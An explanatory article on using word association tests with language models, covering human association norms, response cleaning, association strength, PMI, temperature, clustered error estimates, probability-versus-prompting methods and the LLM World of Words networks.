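# Word association tests on language models: what they measure and how to report them

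## Word association and language models: the background

A word association test presents one word, the cue, and asks for the first word that comes to mind. Psychologists have given such tests to people since about 1880. Researchers now give them in much the same way to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a researcher sends a model the cue *brewery* with an instruction to reply with only the first word that comes to mind, and the model responds *beer*. The researcher repeats this perhaps a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, and records the responses. If the model responds *beer* 97 times and *hops* three times, those counts are the raw data for *brewery*. The researcher then repeats the process with the next cue.

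A cue-list study repeats this procedure for every word on a cue list, a set of cues that represents a topic or category. It uses the counts to measure association, treating a cue and a response as more strongly linked the more often the response follows the cue. Psychologists have a fairly developed account of what underlies this link in people, with some evidence to support it. The question is still open for language models, and the human account suggests what a good answer would need.

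### How psychologists build association norms

*Free Association in a Neural Network* (Richie, Aka and Bhatia, 2022) traces the task to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who used it to study his own mental associations. Wilhelm Wundt and his collaborators timed people's responses, and Sigmund Freud used the task to examine his patients' uncensored thoughts. Psychologists today mostly use it to produce association norms, which are tables that list, for each cue, the words people gave and how many people gave each one. They use these counts to calculate association strength, the share of valid responses to a cue that are a given word.

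For a long time, the standard English table came from the University of South Florida, where researchers gave each of 5,019 cues to about 149 people on average. Between 2011 and 2018, the Small World of Words, an online project that relies on volunteers, collected English responses to more than 12,000 cues. Each volunteer sees 14 to 18 cues, one at a time, and types the first three words that come to mind for each. The published English data include 100 people per cue, so a cue can have up to 300 responses.

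The Small World of Words project now collects data in 20 languages. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) shows the screen for one trial, with the cue *Kälte* (cold) above three boxes, two of them already filled with *Nässe* (wetness) and *Winter*. The German dataset covers 5,877 cues, with responses from 55 people for each. Aeschbach and colleagues excluded participants who wrote several words in more than 30 per cent of their responses or repeated themselves in more than 20 per cent, and they corrected spelling in stages. About 92 per cent of participants remained after the exclusions.

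A test about the first response may still ask for three words because some cues have one response so dominant that it hides the rest. In the English data, *beer* makes up 85 per cent of first responses to *brewery*. De Deyne and Storms (2008), in *Word associations*, give *blood* and *red* as a similar case and argue that several responses per person yield better estimates of weak associations. However, Nelson et al. (2000), in *What is free association and what does it measure?*, asked for two words and found that first responses gave generally reliable estimates of strength, but reliability fell when they added the second responses, which brought in new but weak words.

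Dominance also varies widely from cue to cue. The most common response to *halt* is *stop*, given by about 90 per cent of people, while the most common response to *absolute* is *total*, given by only 12 per cent. A table that lists only the top responses would not show this difference.

The wording of the instruction also affects the answers, even when people take the test. The South Florida researchers asked for a word "meaningfully related or strongly associated" to the cue. The Small World of Words asks only for what comes to mind, and its volunteers name people, films and books more often than the South Florida participants did, though its cue list includes a few proper names, which may have encouraged them.

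### Why psychologists treat the norms as evidence about memory

In a free association trial, the person sees only the cue, so the response has to come from memory. Nelson et al. therefore modelled the task as retrieval, with each possible response drawing on a range of strengths, and the model fitted their data well. The norms also predict what people do in other tasks, which is more persuasive evidence that responses reflect memory than the set-up of the task.

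Aeschbach and colleagues ran several such checks. One used lexical decision, in which people see a string of letters and judge as fast as they can whether it is a real word. The number of times a word appeared as a response anywhere in the German norms correlated with the speed of that judgement at between 0.5 and 0.6 in every age group except first-graders. The word's frequency in film subtitles correlated less closely with speed. Another check used people's ratings of how related two words are. The best measure from the norms correlated with these ratings at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.52 and 0.49 for two language models trained only on text. One of those models did somewhat better than the norms on ratings of single words, such as how concrete or pleasant they are.

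Memory experiments also provide direct evidence. Richie and colleagues took a neural-network model that psychologists had developed for recalling a studied list of words in any order, and trained it on the Small World of Words data. The training improved the model's predictions of how people recall lists, so something in the association data carries over to a task that doesn't ask for associations.

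A second line of work concerns false memory. Participants hear a list such as *nurse, sick, hospital, medicine*, and many later remember hearing *doctor*, which was not on it. One explanation is that each word on the list activates *doctor* a little, through the same links that free association measures. Another is that people store the general meaning of the list, and *doctor* fits it. Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025) compared the two explanations in *How gist and association affect false memory*, using 55 lists. They measured association as the probability that the listed words elicit the missing word in free association, and general meaning by ratings of how well the words on a list fit together. Association was the strongest predictor of false recall immediately after the list. General meaning was the strongest predictor of false recognition, in which participants see the missing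 word and wrongly say they heard it. Association norms therefore help explain false memory, but other factors also contribute, and how much association explains depends on the memory test.

Two reservations about word association tests apply even to people. First, people may use the same process to produce an associate as to rate whether two words are related, in which case agreement between the two tasks is less impressive than it looks. Second, nobody has fully explained why one word comes up rather than another. *Free word association is driven by local response chaining* (2025) tries to explain this. Part of the explanation is that earlier responses influence later ones. A person who has just answered *parasol* with *umbrella* is more likely to answer *acid* with *rain* if that cue comes next. This is why careful experimenters shuffle the cues for each participant, and it is also a reason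 to start a fresh conversation for each trial with a model.

### What a language model does with a cue

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Calvin University's *376 Unit 1*, a set of course notes, defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Developers train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. The trained model can then take some text and assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If a prompt ends with the cue *brewery*, the model might assign 0.9 to *beer*, 0.04 to *hops*, and tiny amounts to thousands of other tokens.

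Sampling turns these probabilities into a response. The software draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next token. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce *beer* on one run and *hops* on the next. How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature.

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and the last layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record these numbers. An internal representation is information in the hidden states that the model can use to produce its output. A word association test records only the words the model produces, so it does not measure hidden states or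 internal representations directly.

After initial training, a language model continues text, and it may continue an instruction with another instruction. Post-training turns it into an assistant that responds to requests. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include other techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it generates an answer.) A chat assistant's responses in an association test therefore reflect both the text it learned from and its later training in how to behave, and response counts alone cannot separate the two.

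### An early attempt with BERT

Before assistants became common, researchers had to find associations in models that could not follow instructions. *WordTies* (Yao, Renwick and Barbosa, 2022) did this with BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence instead of writing from left to right. Earlier methods had scored the similarity between the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent two words. Such a score is the same in both directions, unlike human associations. For example, people associate North Korea with China more closely than China with North Korea.

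Yao and colleagues used BERT to generate sentences instead. Their program placed the cue at a random position in a row of 5 to 16 tokens and left the other positions blank. It then picked a position, filled it with a token from BERT, and repeated this step 100 times without changing the cue. The resulting sentences were often odd. They generated at least 3,000 sentences per cue and scored each response by the share of those sentences in which it appeared, leaving out very common words such as *the*. If *beer* appeared in 600 of 3,000 sentences generated for *brewery*, the score from *brewery* to *beer* would be 0.2. The score from *beer* to *brewery* would come from a different set of sentences, so the two could differ.

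They tried this on 3,000 cues from the Small World of Words, with BERT and two related models. BERT's top-scoring word matched a human association for 37 per cent of the cues, compared with 17 and 25 per cent for the two older methods. For word pairs that appeared in both the human and model data, the direction of the stronger link almost always matched. The strengths of the links agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

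Yao and colleagues also applied the same counting rule directly to BERT's training text, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and 54 per cent of the top words matched people's. Counting which words share a sentence therefore came closer to people's associations than any of the three models did. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring human-like meanings from human-like associations, because the count uses only which words occur together.

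Yao and colleagues could not get good samples from GPT-2, which writes from left to right as today's assistants do. That obstacle has mostly gone, because a researcher can now give an assistant the cue and ask for a word, as the LLM World of Words later did on a large scale. But a prompted test measures how a model responds to a request for an association, whereas Yao and colleagues measured which words appear together in sentences that a model generates without instructions.

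### Two tasks, and two kinds of hundred

Researchers ask for an association in one of two ways. In free association, the model may respond to the cue with any word. In forced choice, it must pick from words given in the prompt. For example, the cue might be *acid* and the options *rain* and *lemon*.

Forced choice makes responses easy to count and reveals differences that free association can hide. If nearly all the responses to *brewery* are *beer*, a hundred free trials will show almost nothing about whether *copper* or *steam* is more closely associated with it, while a forced choice compares the two directly. But because the researcher chooses the options, a strong preference for one does not show that it is strongly associated with the cue. A model that picks *copper* over *steam* 95 times in 100 might never produce either word in free association. Findings from one task should therefore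 not be reported as findings from the other.

Both tasks yield counts out of some total, often 100, that look like human norms but measure something different. The 100 people who answered *brewery* each brought their own history with the word and saw it once. The fact that 85 of them wrote *beer* describes the group. It doesn't measure how often any one of them would write *beer* on another day. One hundred samples from a model are repeated draws from one model under one prompt. If 85 of them are *beer*, the estimated probability that this model produces *beer* with this prompt and these settings is 0.85.

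Drawing more samples from a language model makes the estimate more precise, but only for the prompt and model version tested. With 100 draws, a share of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and with 10,000 draws the margin is less than one point. Neither margin indicates how the share would change if the researcher changed the instruction to "name a related word" or used last month's version of the model. The variation among 100 people gives some indication of what another 100 similar people would say, but a researcher has to try other prompts and models to learn how they affect the results.

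A model's probabilities may in some sense represent a crowd, because the model learned from text by millions of writers. This would help explain why its associations resemble human ones at all. But a researcher cannot pick one writer out of that crowd and ask how old she is or compare her responses with her neighbour's. And while it would be remarkable if 100 people who share a language all gave the same word, 100 samples from a model may all be the same word because the temperature was low.

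The same table of counts can therefore support different claims, and researchers have interpreted it in three ways. One view is that association scores reflect the word meanings a model has learned, including how the cue word relates to other words. Another is that they reveal hidden biases, meaning links between social groups and traits that do not appear when someone asks the model about them directly. A third is that they describe how the model answers one prompt, and may change when the prompt does.

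## How repeated answers become an association score

All three views use the same calculation. A researcher cleans the responses, divides each word's count by a total, sometimes adjusts for words that turn up under every cue, and compares the target cues with the control cues. Each step involves choices that change the score, and some of these choices also change how certain the result looks.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a model associates danger more strongly with nuclear power than with other energy sources. The researcher uses 20 target cues, such as *reactor* and *uranium*, and 20 control cues, such as *turbine* and *coal*. The model responds to each cue 50 times, with one word each time.

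### Cleaning the responses

Suppose the model responds to *reactor* with *nuclear* 30 times, *Nuclear.* 4 times, *meltdown* 6 times, *core* 5 times, *output* twice, *reactor* twice, and a request for more context once. A program that counts exact strings will treat *nuclear* and *Nuclear.* as different words, so the researcher has to merge them. The researcher also has to decide what to do with the five responses that were *output*, *reactor* or the request for context.

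Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) published the largest example of this kind of cleaning in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*. They gave each Small World of Words cue 100 times to three models, Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku, and asked for three words each time. They put everything in lower case, removed *a*, *the* and *to* from the start of responses, corrected spelling, and changed plural nouns to the singular. They also deleted any response that repeated the cue, and any word that appeared twice in the same set of three. Merging variant forms of the cues reduced the list from 12,282 cues to 11,545.

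Rules like these are usually sensible but can go wrong for a particular topic. In a study of danger, changing plurals to singulars could turn *arms*, meaning weapons, into *arm*, so the researcher should check what each rule does to the words that matter most.

Some invalid responses look like ordinary words. Abramski and colleagues found that Mistral gave *output*, *input* and *association* far more often than people did, and most of these were clearly not real associations. They couldn't delete every instance, because *input* is a reasonable response to *feedback* but a very odd one to *monkey*. *Output* is hard to judge as a response to *reactor*, since reactors do have a power output. They left such words in the published data, but when they built networks from it, they kept only words in the dictionary database WordNet. This removed strings such as *printassociatedwordsinputword* but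 not *output*.

Another option is to ask the model again when a response breaks the rules. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Associations to Activations*, using a forced-choice task in which eight models each had to pick two words from a list of 16. About 85 per cent of first responses followed the rules, and repeated requests raised the figure to 96 per cent. The repeat requests used a different prompt, which told the model that its previous answer was invalid, and some used a different temperature. One model's figure rose from 62 to 99 per cent, so more than a third of its usable trials came from a somewhat different procedure. Researchers who repair responses this way should therefore mark which ones they repaired.

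### Choosing the denominator

Association strength is a share, so it needs a total to divide by. In symbols, the strength from a cue c to a response r is

p(r|c) = (number of times r follows c) ÷ (number of valid responses to c)

where p(r|c) means the probability of r given c. If the researcher rejects the last five responses to *reactor*, 45 remain. *Nuclear* then has a strength of 34 ÷ 45, or 0.76. Dividing by all 50 samples would give 0.68.

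A study can divide by all responses or only by the valid ones, but it has to use the same rule throughout, and even then the rule can affect the comparison. Abramski and colleagues kept 100 repetitions per cue by adding blanks where a model had produced too few. After cleaning, 9.1 per cent of the human responses were missing, compared with 1.7 per cent of Haiku's. If a word makes up half the valid responses in both sets, dividing by the full total would give it a strength of about 0.45 for people and 0.49 for Haiku, solely because more of the human responses are missing.

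The problem gets worse when a model declines some cues more often than others. Suppose it declines 25 of the 50 requests about *uranium* and gives a danger word 9 times. Danger words then make up 18 per cent of all samples but 36 per cent of valid responses. A reader needs both counts to see that the second figure comes from only 25 responses.

If each answer contains several words, the researcher must also choose between counting answers and counting words. If *nuclear* appears once in each of 100 three-word answers, it appears in 100 per cent of the answers but makes up only 33 per cent of the words. Schiekiera and colleagues asked for five different words at a time in their free association task, so no word could make up more than 20 per cent of the words for a cue. Association strengths from that study are therefore not on the same scale as those from a study that asks for one word at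 a time.

Many studies then add up the strengths of all the words in a category. Here the category is danger, and the researcher needs a list of danger words that does not depend on which cue produced them. *Meltdown* is on the list and *core* is not, so the danger share for *reactor* is 6 ÷ 45, or 13 per cent. (Some studies of bias count how a model assigns words to social groups instead, which needs a different formula.)

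### How precise one association strength is

Suppose that *accident* never appears among the 50 responses to *turbine*. Its measured strength is zero, and the usual formula for a margin of error also gives zero, even though the true rate is uncertain. A word with a true rate of 6 per cent would be absent from 50 samples about 4.5 per cent of the time (0.94 to the power of 50), so the true rate of *accident* could be as high as about 6 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives a good approximation of this upper limit. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 samples with no *accident* among them.

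A word that appears once is almost as uncertain. One response in 50 is a strength of 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from under 0.1 per cent to about 11 per cent. (A 95 per cent interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated studies.) Human norms have the same weakness. *CLAD*, a database of Chinese word associations, points out that in one earlier set of Chinese norms, 68.8 per cent of the responses to an average cue each came from only one person. All of them receive the same strength, although some are surely stronger than others. Researchers can use a small sample to identify the main responses to a cue, but not to rank the weak ones.

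Asking for several words per answer adds less information than the word count suggests. Schiekiera and colleagues ran the free association prompt, which asks for five words, 126 times per cue and got up to 630 words. But each word a model produces depends on the earlier words in the answer, so an answer that starts with *nuclear* may continue with *power* and *plant*, while one that starts with *chemical* continues differently. The requirement that all five words differ also makes them dependent on each other. The researcher should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the 126 independent answers.

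Separate requests avoid this problem only if each one starts a new conversation. *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials* (Playfoot and Burysek, 2024) reports that, in people, the influence of one response on another disappeared when the two cues were not consecutive. Within a conversation, however, a model's prompt contains all its earlier answers.

### Correcting for words that follow every cue

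Some words are common responses to every cue on a list. In the energy study, *power* might make up 20 per cent of responses to *reactor*, *coal*, *turbine* and every other cue. The strength from *reactor* to *power* would be fairly high, but it wouldn't distinguish *reactor* from the other cues.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing a word's share for one cue with its share across the whole list:

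PMI = log₂[p(r|c) ÷ p(r)]

Here p(r) is the share of all responses, to all cues, that are r. The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings, measured in bits. If *waste* makes up 20 per cent of responses to *uranium* and 5 per cent of responses overall, the ratio is 4, or two doublings, so the PMI is 2 bits. *Power* has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. A stray word such as *output* also gets a score near zero if the model gives it equally often to every cue.

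A word that follows a cue less often than average has a negative PMI, and a word that never follows it has a PMI of minus infinity. Researchers usually replace negative values with zero, which gives positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI. Schiekiera and colleagues used PPMI to reduce the influence of responses that are common across cues. In human data from the English Small World of Words, PPMI-weighted responses predicted people's word-similarity ratings better than raw strengths did. But PPMI assigns zero both to a word the model gives at the usual rate and to a word it hardly ever gives, so it is the wrong choice for studying whether a model avoids certain words.

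PMI also inflates the scores of rare responses. Suppose that *submarine* appears once among the 50 responses to *reactor* and nowhere else in the study's 2,000 responses. Its share for *reactor* is 2 per cent and its overall share is 0.05 per cent, so a single draw gives it a PMI of 5.3 bits, one of the highest scores in the study and well above the 2 bits for *waste*. Researchers can limit this by requiring a minimum count. When they built their networks, Abramski and colleagues dropped every link that occurred only once.

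PMI also depends on the other cues in the list, because they affect p(r). If *nuclear* makes up 60 per cent of responses to *uranium* and 30 per cent of all responses on a list about energy, its PMI is 1 bit. On a general list of thousands of words, its overall share might be 0.1 per cent, and the same responses to *uranium* would give a PMI of 9.2 bits. Schiekiera and colleagues avoided PPMI in one analysis because they wanted to make predictions about words they had held back, and the PPMI totals would have included responses to those words.

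PMI's dependence on the cue list matters even more when half the cues are targets. If danger words make up 18 per cent of responses to the target cues and 9 per cent of responses to the control cues, they make up 13.5 per cent overall. The PMI for the target cues is then only 0.4 bits, although the target rate is twice the control rate. PMI is useful for finding the words that characterise one cue, but a simple difference in shares is easier to interpret in a comparison of two groups of cues.

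### How temperature changes the score

Temperature alters the probabilities from which the software draws a response. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the mechanism: the software divides the model's raw scores for each token by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that starts from the probabilities themselves:

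new p = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the formula squares each one and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has three possible responses to *reactor*, each a single token.

| Response | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nuclear* | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| *power* | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
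| *meltdown* | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

In 50 samples from the same model, *meltdown* would appear about five times at temperature 1, once at 0.5 and ten times at 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so all 50 answers would be *nuclear*, giving it a strength of 100 per cent, and one sample would provide the same information as 50.

Temperature can also enlarge or shrink the difference between two cues. Suppose that a model has only two possible responses to each cue, and gives the danger word with probability 0.55 for one cue and 0.45 for the other. The difference is 10 points at temperature 1, 20 points at 0.5, and 100 points at 0. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10 instead, the difference falls from 20 points to 14 and then 0 at the same temperatures. A researcher who finds a larger difference in one model than in another should first check that both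 ran at the same temperature.

Temperature has a less predictable effect on responses that consist of several tokens. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes applying temperature to whole answers from applying it to one token at a time, which is what language model software normally does. For example, suppose a model given the cue *summer* responds *beach* with probability 0.40, *sunshine* with 0.30 and *sunburn* with 0.30. Suppose also that *beach* is one token, while the other two words both begin with the token *sun*. The token *sun* then has a probability of 0.60, which a temperature of 0.5 raises to 0.69. *Sunshine* and *sunburn* get 0.35 each and *beach* drops to 0.31, so the most common response becomes the least common because of how the model splits words.

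Other sampling settings have similar effects. Schiekiera and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw. With top-p at 0.9, *meltdown* would never appear in the first column of the table.

Temperature affects how often a model gives each answer, but it isn't the only influence. *B-score* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o kept favouring the digit 7 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, though its answers became more spread out. Still, a published association strength is incomplete without the sampling settings.

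### Comparing target and control cues

Suppose every response in the energy study is valid. The model gave 1,000 responses to the target cues, and 180 of them were danger words. It also gave 1,000 responses to the control cues, and 90 of those were danger words. The shares are 18 and 9 per cent, a difference of 9 percentage points.

The simplest way to calculate the uncertainty is to treat all 2,000 responses as independent. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one study to the next, is then

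√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 12 points. This looks like strong evidence that the model associates nuclear power with danger.

The calculation is misleading if the claim is about nuclear words in general. Suppose the target cue *radiation* draws a danger word 70 per cent of the time. About 35 of its 50 responses will be danger words, and so will about 35 of another 50. These responses are good evidence about *radiation* but very little evidence about *isotope* or *fuel rod*. The study has 20 target cues, and a different researcher could have picked 20 others.

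To allow for this, the researcher can treat the cue as the unit of analysis. Each cue then contributes one number, the share of its 50 responses that are danger words. Suppose that these shares have a standard deviation of 20 points among the target cues and 12 points among the control cues. The standard error of the difference is now

√(20² ÷ 20 + 12² ÷ 20) ≈ 5.2 points

With so few cues, the multiplier is slightly larger, about 2.04, and the interval runs from about −2 to 20 points. The estimate is still 9 points, but the data are now compatible with no difference or with a difference twice the estimate.

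Recent work on testing language models recommends the same approach. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. He adapts clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that accounts for how similar the scores within a group are. Each group counts as one observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, while every question counts separately if they are unrelated. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this reasoning to repeated answers and recommends averaging within each question before calculating the error.

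*GYROval* also gives a formula for the size of the problem, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of responses per cue, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same cue. For the target cues in the example, ρ is about 0.26, so the design effect is about 13.5. Dividing 1,000 by 13.5 gives 74, so the 1,000 responses are about as informative about nuclear words in general as 74 responses to 74 different cues would be.

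The error is easy to miss in a published table because the estimate doesn't change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point about repeated rows of data, which narrow the interval by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of repetitions. It therefore fixes the unit of analysis for each measurement before running any tests. In one of its analyses, 134 rows contained only 52 separate units, and elsewhere 195 entries, each with its own identifier, contained only 75 separate prompts. A cue list can have the same problem if it includes *reactor*, *reactors* and *nuclear reactor*, which are closer to one cue than to three.

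### Why more cues help more than more samples

The standard deviation of 20 points among the target cues corresponds to a variance of 400. About 22 of this comes from drawing only 50 samples per cue, and the other 378 comes from real differences between the cues. Drawing more samples per cue reduces only the sampling part, while adding more cues reduces the uncertainty from both sources.

The table below shows how the interval would change under different designs if the difference stayed at 9 points and the cues differed from one another as much as before.

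| Cues in each group | Samples per cue | Total responses | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 2,000 | −2 to 20 |
| 20 | 500 | 20,000 | −1 to 19 |
| 80 | 50 | 8,000 | 4 to 14 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 4 to 14 |

Collecting ten times as many samples from the same cues barely changes the result, but spreading the original 2,000 responses over 200 cues halves the width of the interval. This requires 100 good nuclear cues and 100 good controls, which may be impossible to find for a narrow topic. Ten samples per cue are also too few to describe any one cue well, so a researcher who wants both the overall comparison and the details needs more cues and more samples per cue.

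When cues are scarce, matching each target cue with a control of similar frequency and concreteness can narrow the interval. The calculation above treats the target and control cues as two unrelated groups. With matched cues, the researcher can instead subtract within each pair and analyse the 20 differences. If the paired shares have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to about 1 to 17 points, but it doesn't narrow if they are uncorrelated.

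With 20 cues in each group, even the wider interval is only approximate. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered methods need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false positives 5 per cent of the time can give them 8 to 12 per cent of the time. The approximation is worse when shares pile up near zero, as they will here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas on small samples, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. It offers a Bayesian model in which each group has its own rate, and the data determine how much those rates vary.

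Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates an overall difference while allowing each cue to sit above or below the average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a generalisation of Miller's method and notes that it uses a single figure for how much groups vary. In this example, target cues vary much more than control cues, so the model would fit poorly unless the researcher estimated the two spreads separately.

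Whatever the method, it is worth checking whether one cue accounts for much of the result. If *radiation* has a danger share of 70 per cent, removing it lowers the target average from 18 to about 15 per cent, and the difference from 9 points to about 6. A plot of all 40 shares would make such an outlier obvious.

### When the narrower interval is correct

The interval of 6 to 12 points is acceptable if the claim covers only the 40 listed cues. Another run of the study would then use the same cues, so only the sampling would vary. An exact calculation for fixed cues gives an interval of 6.4 to 11.6 points, slightly narrower than the one calculated by pooling all the responses.

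This is sometimes the right claim. A researcher who wants to know how a model responds to the names of the 27 member states of the European Union can test every one of them, and there are no other member states to generalise to. A company that wants to check the names of its own products is in the same position. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and others for the principle that the need for clustering depends on how the researcher sampled the units, and that correlation within clusters is not enough to require it.

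In most cue-list studies, however, the list represents a larger set of words. The narrow interval supports the claim that "the model gave more danger words to these 20 nuclear cues than to these 20 controls," but the claim that "the model associates nuclear power with danger" needs the wide one. Even the wide interval assumes that the cues behave like a random sample of nuclear words. If the researcher picked *radiation* and *fallout* because they seemed likely to produce danger words, no formula can correct for that. Neither interval covers other prompts or models.

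### Counting samples or reading probabilities

Some developers let researchers see the probabilities from which the model draws each token. A researcher can give the model the usual association prompt and read the probability of *meltdown* as the next token, without drawing any samples. If a word has several tokens, the researcher multiplies together the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. The researcher must also add the probabilities of variants such as *Meltdown*.

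The result is the strength the researcher would get from an unlimited number of samples at temperature 1. This makes weak associations much easier to study. Estimating a rate of 0.4 per cent to within 0.1 points would take about 15,000 samples, while one pass through the model gives the probability. But exact probabilities remove only the sampling error. In the energy study, using them for the same 40 cues would still leave an interval of about −1 to 19 points.

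Reading probabilities isn't always possible. When a model writes out its reasoning first, its answer depends on that reasoning, which changes from run to run, so there is no single answer probability to read. Many services also hide the probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which were still available with next-token probabilities.

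A separate debate, often described as prompting versus probabilities, is about whether to measure how likely a model is to produce some text or to ask the model a question about the text. Both methods can use exact probabilities.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compare two ways of testing what a model has learned. To test its English grammar, for example, a researcher can give it *The keys to the cabinet* and compare the probabilities of *are* and *is*, or quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy compared the first, direct method with three kinds of question, in tasks on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. They used six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The direct method nearly always did best. The further a question was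 from plain word prediction, the less its answers agreed with the direct probabilities.

They concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. They added that prompting can be useful, and that they had tested few prompts and no chat models. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models.

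Later results are more mixed. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models on how emphasis affects whether a sentence is true. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend, and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but the same sentence with the stress on *teacher* is false. The direct method beat chance in every model and did better than prompting in the small ones, which fits Hu and Levy's results. But in some of the larger models, a forced choice between the two sentences did better. The best score, 95 per cent, came from the largest of Google's Gemma 4 models that he tested.

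Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, which distorts the probabilities of sentences that contain them. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which are even less likely in ordinary text. Accuracy fell more for the direct method than for forced choice, and forced choice did significantly better in 12 cases, up from 5. His explanation applies to association too. A model may strongly connect two words but rarely put them next to each other, because most writers take the connection for granted.

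*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as the one from *some* to *not all*. Measuring probabilities directly gave lower accuracy than prompting in nearly all models, and the paper concludes that the two methods capture substantially different aspects of a model's behaviour.

None of these studies used word association, and all of them scored the methods against right answers. An association study has no right answers, so it can't show in the same way that one method is more accurate. But the distinction between the methods still applies, because the probability of *meltdown* after an association prompt and its probability in an ordinary sentence about a reactor are different measurements. Researchers should name the one they used, and they can report both if the probabilities are available.

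Asking a model to estimate the percentages gives a third measurement. Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, as a typical member of a particular group. They recorded both the probabilities of the answer options and the percentages that the models wrote when asked for them. The written percentages were closer to the real survey results, but the most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37 per cent of questions. So if a researcher asks a model what share of people would respond to *reactor* with *meltdown*, the reply is an estimate about people, and may be quite different from how often the model itself gives that response.

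## The view that associations map a model's word meanings

Abramski and colleagues built the LLM World of Words because they believe that a model's associations contain information about how it relates concepts. They draw on research on people, in which psychologists often describe semantic memory, the store of general knowledge about words and concepts, as a network. A single response to *doctor* reveals little, but linking thousands of cues to their responses produces a network in which *doctor* is close to *nurse* and *hospital* and far from *anchor*. A word's position in this network roughly describes its meaning. If a model's responses also form an orderly network that behaves like networks of human associations, then on this view the network shows which concepts the model relates and how strongly.

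Researchers used to study a model's word meanings by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Older models stored one fixed list per word. Newer models compute a different list each time a word appears, so *bank* has different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Abramski and colleagues argue that converting these into one list per word can distort the similarities between words, and that differences in model design make it hard to compare models with each other or with people. Prompting works with almost any model and lets researchers reuse tasks that psychologists already understand. Abramski and colleagues accept that the responses can be highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

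### Building the LLM World of Words

Abramski and colleagues used Mistral 7B (2023), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). They gave each model 12,282 cues 100 times each and asked for three words per answer, which produced more than 3 million responses per model.

The prompt contained instructions to "write the first 3 words you associate to it separated by a comma", add no other text, and keep answers as short as possible. It included one example, with *sea* labelled as the input and *water, beach, sun* as the output. These labels probably explain Mistral's stray responses of *input* and *output*. The example may also have made the models more likely to give short, common nouns.

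Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, point out that Abramski and colleagues did not give the temperature in their paper or code, or supply it on request. Without the temperature, it is hard to interpret how varied the responses are.

After cleaning the human and model responses in the same way, Abramski and colleagues built one network for people and one for each model. They linked each cue to each of its responses and weighted the link by the number of times that response occurred. They then merged opposite links between two words into one link with no direction, keeping the larger weight. For example, if *cat* follows *dog* 20 times and *dog* follows *cat* 25 times, the merged link has a weight of 25. Finally, they dropped rare links and words missing from WordNet, and kept the largest connected group of words.

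| | People | Mistral | Llama3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses after cleaning | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Words in the final network | 24,308 | 20,339 | 38,987 | 15,596 |
| Links in the final network | 317,344 | 199,103 | 546,866 | 64,599 |
| Human links missing from the model's network | – | 69% | 70% | 84% |
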